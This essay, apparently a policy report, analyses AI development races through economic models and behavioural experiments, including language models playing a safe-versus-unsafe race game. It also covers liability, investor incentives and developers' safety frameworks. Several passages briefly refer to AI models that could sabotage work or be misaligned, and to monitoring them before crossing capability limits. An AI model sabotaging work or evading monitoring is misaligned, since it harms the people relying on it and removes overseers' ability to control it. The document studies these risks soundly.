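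### Being first or being right

*Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (Bai, 2022) models two rivals, each unsure whether its product is any good. Each can pay to investigate for as long as it likes, then launch or give up. The first to launch earns more, and neither sees what the other has discovered or done.

An investigation may prove that the product is good or that it is bad. Bai assumes that proof arrives faster for a bad product, so a period without proof is encouraging. Suppose a developer starts by thinking the product is equally likely to be good or bad, and proof would arrive at a rate of 0.3 a month for a bad product and 0.1 for a good one. After three months without proof, the chance that the product is good has risen to 65%. But the chance that the rival has already launched has risen too, so each extra month of study is worth less.

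A player with no rival would investigate until it was confident enough to launch or give up. With a hidden rival, a doubtful player investigates for a while and then launches at an unpredictable moment. If both players start out fairly optimistic, there is an equilibrium in which neither investigates and each launches or gives up at random. This can happen even when the investigation is free, because the time it takes gives the rival a chance to go first. For an AI developer, cheaper safety tests would not remove that risk, but faster ones would reduce it.

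Bai contrasts this with a model by Bobtcheff and colleagues (2021), in which a launch is visible but a decision to give up may not be. A player who has seen no launch then has to consider that its rival may have found a fault and quietly dropped out, so it investigates for longer before launching. AI releases partly resemble both models. The launch is public, but the decision to launch and much of the preparation are not. When OpenAI announced that it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it gave its competitors a reason to look for the same fault in their own models, which a silent cancellation would not have done.

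### Seeing a rival's strength and seeing that it has stopped

Armstrong and colleagues find that information can make a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh find that a different kind of information can end one if it arrives promptly. In Armstrong's model, the teams differ in strength and each chooses its safety once, so a team can learn only how close its rival is and cannot respond to the rival's restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms advance at the same speed and can watch each other over time. Each firm already knows how strong its rival is while the rival is still developing, but needs to know whether it has stopped.

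The figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published contain some of each. Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measures, and cross each limit only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. A developer keeping to such a limit would want to know that its rivals had stopped there too. A full loss curve also shows rivals how far apart they are, which may encourage them to cut corners if the gap is small and a small lead is worth a lot. An outside checker who confirmed only that a developer was below the limit would reveal less about its position.

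A third kind of information is how a rival makes progress. Anthropic removed much of this from METR's report before publication. McCandlish accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

It is also unclear how well pretraining loss would show that a rival had stopped. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that scores may be hard to compare between developers that train on different data and split text into tokens differently. The measure also leaves out everything a model learns in later stages of training. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart, because nearly all the progress between them came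 from those later stages. A rival watching only this number would have thought OpenAI had stopped.

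## Do people in experiments take the risks that the models predict?

In the race models, each developer works out its best move and plays it. Nobody can run a controlled experiment on rival AI companies, so the closest evidence comes from volunteers who play simplified races for small sums of money.

### A race between volunteers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online and paired them to play companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, both players choose at the same time between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moves a player one step forward and an unsafe choice moves them 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also has a higher immediate payoff. Against a safe rival it pays 2.4 units, compared with 1 for safe development, and against an unsafe rival it pays 2, compared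 with 0.6.

The race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average, with a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth on. Whoever is further ahead at the end wins 100 units, worth £2, and players who tie split the prize. The winner, but not the loser, may then suffer a setback that wipes out everything they earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner chose unsafe development, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game. A winner who did so in three of nine rounds in the 60% version faces a 20% risk. Each player sees the other's last move, earnings, risk and progress.

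The paper's formulas give these average earnings, in units, for players who never change their choice.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

When the maximum risk is 60% or 90%, two safe players do much better than two unsafe ones, and neither safe player gains by switching to constant unsafe play. But a player whose rival is always unsafe still does better by being unsafe too. A less risky way to get ahead of a rival who is always safe is to make a single unsafe choice. This puts the player half a step ahead, and over nine rounds it carries a risk of only 10% even when the maximum is 90%.

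Fernández Domingos and Han compare two fixed strategies, always safe and always unsafe, with two that copy the rival's last move, one starting safe and the other unsafe. When the maximum risk is 10% or 60%, only the strategies that start unsafe survive in equilibrium. At 90%, only the copier that starts safe survives. Against an unsafe rival, it stays half a step behind for the whole race and loses, so it never faces the setback. The theory predicts that players will almost always choose unsafe moves at the two lower risk levels and almost never at the highest.

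### What the planned tests found

The researchers preregistered their main hypotheses, recording them publicly before collecting data. They expected more safe choices at 90% than at 60%. They also expected participants' general attitude to risk to predict how often participants chose unsafe development. The researchers measured this attitude beforehand with a choice among six coin-toss gambles.

The data supported neither hypothesis. Of 471 people recruited, 340 finished, and the main regressions use 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. They chose unsafe development 55.8% of the time at the 60% maximum and 56.4% at the 90% maximum. Participants who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to choose unsafe development.

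Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% version after seeing that early results did not fit their model. Players in that version chose unsafe development 64% of the time. The difference from each of the other versions is only just statistically significant. The versions also ran on different dates with different people. South Africans made up 69% of the participants in the 10% version, compared with 23% in the 60% version. The difference is no longer significant after controlling for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, and allowing for paired players influencing each other.

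### How players reacted to their rival

The title's claim about falling behind comes from an exploratory analysis, in which the researchers looked for the pattern after their planned tests had failed. Such findings are better treated as hypotheses to test in a new experiment.

The clearest pattern is that players were more likely to choose unsafe development when their rival had just chosen it. The coefficient on the rival's last move, in log-odds, is between 0.61 and 0.86 in all four of the main regression models that include it. At 0.61, a player who would otherwise choose unsafe development half the time chooses it 65% of the time after the rival does.

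The evidence on race position is weaker. In the simpler models, being ahead is associated with slightly *more* unsafe play (0.106 and 0.065, neither significant at the 5% level). The effect in the paper's title appears only when the model lets the influence of position depend on what both players did in the last round. Adding the coefficients gives the effect of being one step further ahead for each combination of the players' last-round choices.

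| Last round | Without a control for the player's first choice | With that control |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | −0.24 (p = 0.11) | −0.30 (p = 0.048) |
| Only the rival unsafe | −0.04 | −0.08 |
| Only the player unsafe | +0.21 | +0.17 |
| Both unsafe | +0.25 | +0.21 |

A negative number means that players who are ahead choose unsafe development less often than those who are behind. This pattern is clear only after a round in which both players chose safe development, and even then it is significant in only one of the two models. After a player's own unsafe choice, the sign reverses. The paper does not report whether the sums in the lower three rows differ from zero. The effect of being ahead is also hard to separate from a player's willingness to take risks, because players usually get ahead in this game by choosing unsafe development more often than their rivals.

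Players whose first choice was unsafe tended to make more unsafe choices later (a coefficient of 0.29). The coefficient falls to about 0.21 and is no longer significant at the 5% level when the statistical model includes the previous round's moves.

The researchers had preregistered a type of regression that allows each pair its own general tendency towards unsafe play. In this regression, the coefficient for the rival's last move drops to 0.28 (p = 0.057), and the one for race position is −0.29 (p = 0.064). The strongest predictor is now the player's own last move, with a coefficient of −0.62, meaning that people tended to switch back to safe play after an unsafe choice. Some of the apparent response to the rival may therefore reflect differences between pairs that settled into safe play and pairs that did not. None of the main models explains much of the round-to-round variation.

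The game also leaves out most of what makes a release decision difficult. A setback takes away only the winnings of the player who took the risk, whereas a dangerous AI model can harm people who had no say. Players could see the exact size of their risk on the screen, so the experiment did not test the effects of over-optimistic estimates or of hidden progress in a race. The participants were members of the public playing for a few pounds, while a company has investors, lawyers and a reputation, and several people have to agree to a release.

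### Language models in the same game

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, reused the human data in *Humans Are More Diverse* and had language models play the same game against copies of themselves.

A model can return a valid move without understanding the game, so the researchers first tested comprehension, but only in Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. It recalled the rules correctly in 97% of its answers and looked up a single round's payoff correctly every time. It was much less accurate at working out the current state of the race (37%), updating that state after a move (22%) and calculating an expected payoff (17%). The researchers did not give this test to the seven models whose play they compared with people's, so it is unclear how well those models understood the race.

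The wording of the game also affected how Qwen played. The researchers retold the game through different stories and replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. Qwen played differently in six of the stories than in a plain version when P meant safe, but played the same in all of them when Q meant safe, although the rules had not changed. It also failed the comprehension test for this version, so Pham and colleagues do not treat these moves as strategy.

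The seven models differed widely in how often they chose unsafe development over the first five rounds. GPT-5 nano chose it 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33%, GPT-5.4 nano 54%, and the three Gemini models between 73% and 83%. People chose it 56% of the time. The next table shows how the maximum risk changed the rate of unsafe choices for the five models with published figures. Each model's figure comes from 20 players, and the human figures leave out the first round. All figures are rounded to whole percentages.

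| Player | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

Claude Opus 5 came closest to the sharp switch from unsafe to safe choices that the theory predicts. It chose the unsafe option almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Its overall rate of 33% unsafe choices implies that it already chose the safe option almost every time at 60% risk, where the theory predicts unsafe choices.

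GPT-5.4 nano behaves like people on average, but its choices depend much less on the rival's last move. In a statistical model fitted to predict each population's next move, the rival's last move accounts for 48% of the predictive weight for people and 7% for GPT-5.4 nano. For Claude Sonnet 5, whose average is far from the human one, it accounts for 51%.

Races with three to five players gave mixed results on whether players take more risks when they fall behind. GPT-5 nano chose unsafe development 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When the prompt described its company's executive as keen on risk, the pattern reversed, with 50% when last and 63% when leading. Pham and colleagues suspect that this is because players who choose unsafe development more often tend to end up in front, which is also a problem for the human data. The description of the executive had a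 far larger effect than position. Changing it from the most cautious to the boldest raised the rate of unsafe development by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

### When the pay rewards variance

In an AI race experiment, participants took more risk than the theory predicts when the maximum risk was 90%. In an experiment on research funding, most participants took too little risk.

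In *The Risk of Caution* (2020), Carson, Graff Zivin and colleagues asked 191 master's students in business and finance to act as the head of a company's research division. The students chose among projects that seven reviewers had each scored from 1 to 5. A computer then drew each project's result at random from a distribution with the same average and variance as its reviewers' scores. The students knew that results would vary more for projects the reviewers disagreed about more.

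In each session, only the best totals earned a prize, with $25 for the top quarter and $100 for the top tenth. Everyone also received $15 for taking part, however low their total. A student who wanted a prize should therefore have picked the higher-variance project when two had the same average, however much they disliked risk.

Students picked the project with the lower variance 75% of the time. Raising a project's variance from a low to a high value cut its chance of selection by 5 percentage points before the researchers printed the variance next to the average, and by 9 points afterward. In a third task, students spent a fixed budget on several projects. Students with smaller budgets were about twice as reluctant to choose high-variance projects.

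This caution reduced students' chances of winning a prize. The quarter who chose the most variable projects were three times as likely to win as the quarter who chose the least variable. Confusion does not seem to explain the caution, because students who used their whole budget, as the pay encouraged them to, also avoided variance. Students who had worked in research and development avoided it less, as did the 12% who liked risk in a separate set of gambles.

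Other decision-makers have shown the opposite preference. *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) asked 313 biomedical scientists with grants from the US National Institutes of Health to rank research proposals. They slightly preferred proposals on which reviewers disagreed, and would accept an average score 0.1 points lower, on a nine-point scale, for an increase of 1 in the variance of the scores. The preference was stronger for work close to their own field. The scientists may have seen disagreement as a sign of an original idea rather than valuing the risk itself.

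### Why the results differ

In the AI race, the unsafe choice pays more in every round and moves the player faster, so its benefits are immediate and visible. In the funding experiment, variance was useful only because of how the prizes worked, and students had to reason about the top of the distribution to see this. Someone who likes visible gains and dislikes variance would therefore choose unsafe development in the race and the consistent project in the funding task. This seems the most likely explanation, though nobody has tested it directly.

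Players in the race also saw a rival pull ahead or drop back after every move. The students in the funding experiment competed against classmates whose choices they could not see, and learned where they stood only at the end. If people take risks mainly in response to a rival's latest move, the students had no such move to respond to.

Players in the race also had only one way to catch up, and they could not work harder, spend more or quit. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, a laboratory experiment in which players chose how much to invest in research, tied players invested the most and players who were behind invested the least. A player who can invest less may gradually give up after falling behind, as in the models where a follower eventually drops out. A game without that option therefore probably exaggerates how often falling behind leads to danger.

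None of these experiments tests Cabral's version of the theory that laggards gamble. A test would need players who can see who is ahead and who choose between a steady move and a variable one with about the same average. The funding experiment offered choices with equal averages but had no visible race. Players in the AI race could see who was ahead, but their choices had different averages.

It is also unclear whether a company's managers would see delay or release as the cautious choice. Managers who disliked variance as much as the students did could hold a model back because a delay lowers the chance of serious harm to the public, or release it on schedule because a delay may make the company's own future less certain if a rival is close behind.

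## Who gains when a risky release succeeds, and who pays when it fails?

So far, whoever chose the fast path bore its full loss of 80, but a developer often bears only part of the harm its release causes.

Suppose the developer can lose at most 30. The other 50 falls on people outside the company, who cannot recover it because the company has run out of money, they cannot prove what caused the harm, or the law does not make the company pay. The developer now values the fast path at 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 30 = 15. For society as a whole, it is still worth 10, the same as the slow path. The difference of 5 is the average loss to outsiders.

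A developer in this position takes too much risk. It prefers the fast path until the chance of disaster reaches 20%, but the slow path becomes better for society at 10%. At 19%, the expected gain from the fast path is 10.5 for the developer and 1 for society.

The developer also has less reason to investigate. A perfect study is worth 8 to the developer when it stands to lose 80, but only 3 when it stands to lose 30. In the second case, the developer would refuse a delay that reduced its payoff by 5, even though society would benefit from the delay.

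### When the harm exceeds what a company can pay

A company cannot pay out more than it has. Limited liability also protects its shareholders, who can lose the money they put into their shares but not their homes or savings. Lawyers call a person or company that cannot pay what a court awards "judgment-proof". In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that such parties take too little care, engage in risky activities too often and have too little reason to buy insurance.

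The size of the problem depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Suppose the developer can spend 3 on safeguards that halve the chance of disaster, and a court would consider it careless to skip them. Suppose also that the 30 it can lose is all damages. The table shows what the fast path is worth at two levels of danger. The slow path is worth 10 in both cases.

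| Chance of disaster | Society | Developer under strict liability | Developer under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, no safeguards | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| 5%, with safeguards | 12 | 14.5 | 16 |
| 30%, no safeguards | −10 | 5 | 5 |
| 15%, with safeguards | 2 | 9.5 | 14 |

Negligence works better in the first two rows. The developer adds the safeguards because they free it from all damages, whereas under strict liability it skips them because they cost more than they save. Strict liability works better in the last two rows. The developer would have to pay damages even after taking care, so it takes the slow path, as society would want. Under negligence, it adds the safeguards and releases a model with a 15% chance of disaster, unless the court considers the release itself careless.

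The largest developers can pay for a great deal of harm. Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's filing to sell shares to the public. But US government agencies value preventing one death at more than $10 million. At that rate, 100,000 deaths would be valued at at least $1 trillion, not far below Anthropic's market value in late November. Anthropic would therefore be unable to pay the damages it owed only after the very worst outcomes. Much smaller damages would exceed what a small developer that publishes open weights could pay.

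### Who gains from a wider spread?

Many technology companies pay staff partly in stock options, which let the holder buy shares later at a fixed price. Suppose that price is 100. On the slow path, the shares will certainly be worth 110, so an option is worth 10. On the fast path, the shares will be worth 130 with probability 0.8 and 30 with probability 0.2, which also averages 110. An option is then worth 30 in the good case and nothing in the bad one, or 24 on average. The holder therefore prefers the fast path even though the shares are worth no more on average.

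Debt has a similar effect on shareholders. If the company is worth 110 and owes lenders 50, the slow path leaves shareholders 60. The fast path leaves them either 80 or nothing, with an average of 64, and the lenders lose an average of 4.

Anthropic's contracts for computing power resemble a large debt, because it must pay for much of the capacity even if it does not use it. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), a critical column, puts these commitments at roughly $500 billion, and thezvi at about $800 billion. Moving slowly therefore also carries risks for the company. Its revenue depends on how much customers use the models, so slower growth could leave it short of cash, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains.

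People who already own valuable shares have more to lose than people with options. Anthropic's seven founders hold about 10% of the company, a stake worth roughly $150 billion at the IPO price, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). A 10% fall in the share price would cost them about $15 billion on paper. They have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, so they personally have less to gain or lose.

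### What could a failure cost the developer?

A developer can lose more than damages. If a disaster also destroyed its future profits, the most it could lose would rise, and it would accept less risk. The table shows the highest chance of disaster at which the developer still does better on the fast path than on the slow path.

| What the developer would lose in a disaster | Highest chance it accepts |
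|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 30 | 20% |
| 80 | 10% |
| 180 | 5% |

The last row describes a developer whose losses would exceed the harm it caused, perhaps because an accident that did limited damage frightened away all its customers. This developer would be more careful than society needs. The same company can thus be too careful about embarrassing failures and not careful enough about catastrophes.

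Customers are in a good position to punish a failure. Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many customers have no long-term contract. Amodei has argued that safe models sell better because companies want models they can control and understand (Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025)). Fortune (2026) suggested that even withholding Mythos Preview could benefit a company preparing to sell shares in the long run. But customers who are free to leave after an accident can also leave for a rival's better model.

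One developer's accident can also damage the reputations of its rivals, even careful ones that did nothing to cause it. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any developer's model could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that hurt its own business (Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). A careless developer therefore bears only part of the reputational harm it causes.

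Staff can also push for caution. In September 2026, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned publicly, accusing his employer and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that workers at several companies then urged their executives to pause development. Companies compete hard for these workers. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. But the share sale was expected to make thousands of current and former Anthropic employees millionaires on paper, so many of them would lose money if a long delay hurt the company.

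### What the companies tell investors

A company selling shares to the public for the first time must list what could go wrong. Anthropic's filing of 26 October 2026 has 93 pages of such risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The length of the list is weak evidence of how likely these outcomes are, because companies routinely include many risks to protect themselves from later lawsuits. The filing's descriptions of how the business makes money are more useful.

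In an earlier draft, Anthropic said that new models drive customer use and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to remain competitive (The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*). It added that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled people, and that the returns on safety spending are unclear. It also told investors that pausing training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026).

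Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering, the largest on record, by selling shares at $83 each. On 19 November, the first day of trading, the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. The company's value briefly passed $2 trillion but had fallen to around $1.3 trillion by the end of the month, Scripps News reports. Investors reprice a public company every trading day, but the price can't show how they weigh safety. On 24 November the shares fell below $83 before the market opened, the same day Axios published a story about unsafe models. Technology shares had been falling for weeks, so the story may have had little to do with the drop.

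Outside shareholders cannot force Anthropic to release a model. The founders jointly control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, elects three of the seven directors and helps to choose a fourth. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, a legal form that lets directors weigh the public good against profit. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, points out in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the trust cannot make everyday decisions and may be unable to remove a majority of the board. The arrangement protects the founders from investors who want faster releases, but it gives outsiders little power to slow the founders down.

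OpenAI has not yet gone public and depends on private investors. In October 2026 it was telling them that growth had sped up after it launched GPT-6 Astra, with revenue running at $50 billion a year, according to The Paypers. It was reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion, before counting the new money. Seeking investment on those terms gives a company a strong reason to show that each release brings growth, and a delay could make the next round harder to raise.

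### Employees who fear that profit will win

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies, who said many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some wanted to keep such models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Researchers and employees feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several said their executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

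OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back "even when it costs us". According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, executives do not directly answer the charge about profit in the story.

The employees could see test results that outsiders could not, and two dozen sources are harder to dismiss than one. They also had reason to stay anonymous, since OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers the month before. But readers can't tell how many of the sources worked at each company, how many shared the fear about profits or how many colleagues disagreed. Worried people are also more likely to talk to a reporter. Most importantly, the fear is a prediction about what executives will do, and Mills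 does not describe a case in which executives overruled a safety finding to make money. Six days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models and accepted "costly delays".

### Should the law make developers pay more?

Developers already have a legal duty to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage property, as Lawfare explains. US courts may decide that reasonable care means more than the industry usually takes, so a developer cannot escape liability just because its rivals tested as little as it did. In 2025 and 2026, people disagreed about whether this duty is enough.

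Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants strict liability. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, activities whose operators must pay for injuries even if they took every precaution. Strict liability would deter the release in the last row of the table of legal rules. It would also spare victims from proving carelessness, which is hard when the developer holds the test records. Its effect weakens once the harm exceeds what the developer can pay.

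In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes keeping negligence and extending it. The developer's duty would cover economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would. Courts would also borrow the malfunction doctrine from product law, which lets a victim use the failure itself as evidence that a product was defective, without identifying the exact defect. That would help when nobody can explain why a model acted as it did.

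Insurance could cover losses that a developer cannot afford, and insurers could charge careless developers more. But Anthropic told investors that the insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Insurers are also withdrawing from smaller risks. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that US state regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. OpenAI has discussed setting up its own insurance company, according to *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*. Unless that company bought cover from other insurers, it could pay out only what OpenAI had put in, so it would add little protection against a loss OpenAI could not afford.

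Amodei argues in an essay of 30 November 2026, which thezvi quotes at length, that developers should pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, and that obeying safety laws should not shield them. He thinks liability is not enough and also wants regulation, including independent testing before release. The judgment-proof problem supports him on this point, because a court can only divide up what the company has left after the harm, while a regulator can stop the release beforehand.

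Others think new obligations would do more harm than they prevent. In a 2025 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, the writer imagines a man who finds a spring whose water gives people human intelligence, and asks whether he should be liable for everything they later do with it. The writer thinks that nobody could build an industry on those terms. The argument is strongest against making developers pay for every misuse by a customer, and weaker when the developer knew that its safeguards did not work or when the model caused the harm on its own.

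Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video startup Argil, objects to Amodei's proposed regulation. He argues that if rules apply only to the leading developers, which can afford large legal teams, those companies will write the rules and shut out newcomers (Freedom Bunker (2026)). A rule that cost each developer $50 million a year would take about 0.3% of what Anthropic earned in the third quarter of 2026 alone, but could stop a small company from ever competing at the frontier. Exempting small companies would protect startups like Argil, but would not help one that later wanted to train a leading model. Fixed costs are a good reason to keep paperwork light, but a weaker argument against liability for harm, since a company that causes no harm has no damages to pay.

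Jensen Huang, the former head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also opposes new regulation. He says developers already face "incredible" civil and criminal liability if their models cause damage (Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*). Criminal liability matters because executives can go to prison even if the company has no money left. But prosecutors would usually have to show that a particular person knew of the danger or ignored it, which is difficult when the developer's own tests did not show how large the danger was.

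## What do developers' own rules say when the evidence is inconclusive?

Courts and customers can punish a developer only after a release has gone wrong. Before the release, the developer mostly follows its own safety framework, a public document that links test results to safeguards and release decisions. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the frameworks later served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

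Because tests often leave a developer unsure whether its model is dangerous, a framework matters most for what it requires when there is doubt.

### The three frameworks

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April 2026, and version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) from April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its framework by August 2026 because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's highest danger levels.

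All three companies use capability thresholds. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice make a known biological threat. It reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the rule | Ability to help make known or new chemical and biological weapons, to sabotage, or to automate research | High or Critical ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | "Critical capability levels" for misuse, and for misaligned models and automated research |
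| What the company should show | A "strong argument" that a catastrophe has not become much more likely | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | A safety case, meaning a documented argument that the risk is acceptable |
| What happens when tests are unclear | Has added safeguards when it could not rule out a dangerous ability | Has treated the model as over the threshold | Uses early-warning tests, meant to raise an alert before a model reaches the level |
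| Who decides | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | An internal governance body |
| What the rule blocks | Nothing outright, but Anthropic promises delays in two situations that depend on its rivals | Release at High, and also further development at Critical, until safeguards are good enough | Broad release, until the governance body approves the safety case |

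Crossing a threshold in the table does not by itself rule out a release. OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise to hold a model back until they judge its safeguards adequate. Anthropic promises less. It plans to have some safeguards whatever other companies do. It also lists stricter standards that it thinks every developer should meet, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The developer therefore bears the burden of proof, but also judges whether it has met it. The words *strong*, *sufficiently* and *acceptable* have no fixed meaning. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review from 2025, objects that OpenAI does not specify a level of assurance for its safeguards, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". One company could call safeguards sufficient if they stop 99% of dangerous requests, and another if they stop 80%. *Google DeepMind's Frontier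 Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of that company's updated framework, similarly criticises its reliance on internal judgement, though it considers the update an improvement overall.

Anthropic used to list specific controls for future models, but came to find the lists too rigid. It now expects developers to make a case that their models are safe, and warns that developers may have very different ideas of what a good case is. It would prefer outside bodies to judge these cases.

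### Adding safeguards unless the danger is ruled out

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, then in force, Anthropic could release a model with ordinary safeguards only if it could show that the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the policy's thresholds. It could not show this for biological weapons. In one of its trials, people with the model's help scored about 2.5 times as high on a plan for acquiring such weapons as people with only the internet.

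Anthropic released Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards although it had not established that the model was over the threshold, and it described the step as precautionary and provisional. The safeguards included classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, rewards for people who find ways around those classifiers, and tighter security against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic ruled out the same danger for Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, and released it the same day with ordinary safeguards.

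OpenAI did much the same two months later with ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but as a precaution it treated the model as High in biology and chemistry and switched on the safeguards for that level. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had outlined stronger safeguards and wider testing in June 2025 because its models were getting close to the High threshold.

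A developer can reasonably take precautions against a danger that it thinks unlikely. Take the fast path again, which is worth 20 − 100*p* when the chance of danger is *p*. Suppose that safeguards cost 2 and cut the loss from a dangerous model from 80 to 40. The release is then worth

0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 40 − 2 = 12 when *p* is 10%, and 18 − 60*p* in general.

Safeguards are worthwhile once *p* is above 5%, and the slow path, worth 10, becomes the best choice once *p* is above 13.3%. A developer that waited for proof of danger before adding safeguards would therefore add them far too late. If its best estimate after testing is 7.7%, as in the earlier example of a clean test result, the model is probably safe, but safeguards are still worthwhile.

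A developer also cannot rule out a danger it considers 20% likely, but by the same arithmetic, safeguards that only halve the loss would no longer be enough to justify the release. The decision then depends on how well the safeguards work, which is also uncertain. Anthropic says it expects to keep meeting its own standard for known chemical and biological weapons, but cannot guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting.

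OpenAI applied the same standard at the Critical level in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Because the rules for that level also cover development, OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements.

### When a developer can no longer rule much out

The standard sorts models well only while some of them are clearly below the threshold. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the company's threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic therefore wrote a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised to do for all its later frontier models, whether or not they crossed the threshold.

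The research threshold has since caused the most trouble. Under version 3.4, it is met if models become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI could plausibly double the rate of AI progress. For example, if developers' computing power and efficiency each normally triple every year, the combined gain is 9-fold in one year and 81-fold in two. The rate of progress has doubled when developers make that 81-fold gain in a single year. Doubling the researchers' output would usually less than double the rate of progress.

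Anthropic clarified this definition in April 2026 and revised it in July, adding that AI does not meet the threshold merely by offsetting a slowdown from other causes, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic says that the model does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true because the rule covers a doubling that Anthropic observes *or expects*. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR had concluded from the same rule and her colleagues' investigation of Anthropic that the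 company had already crossed the threshold.

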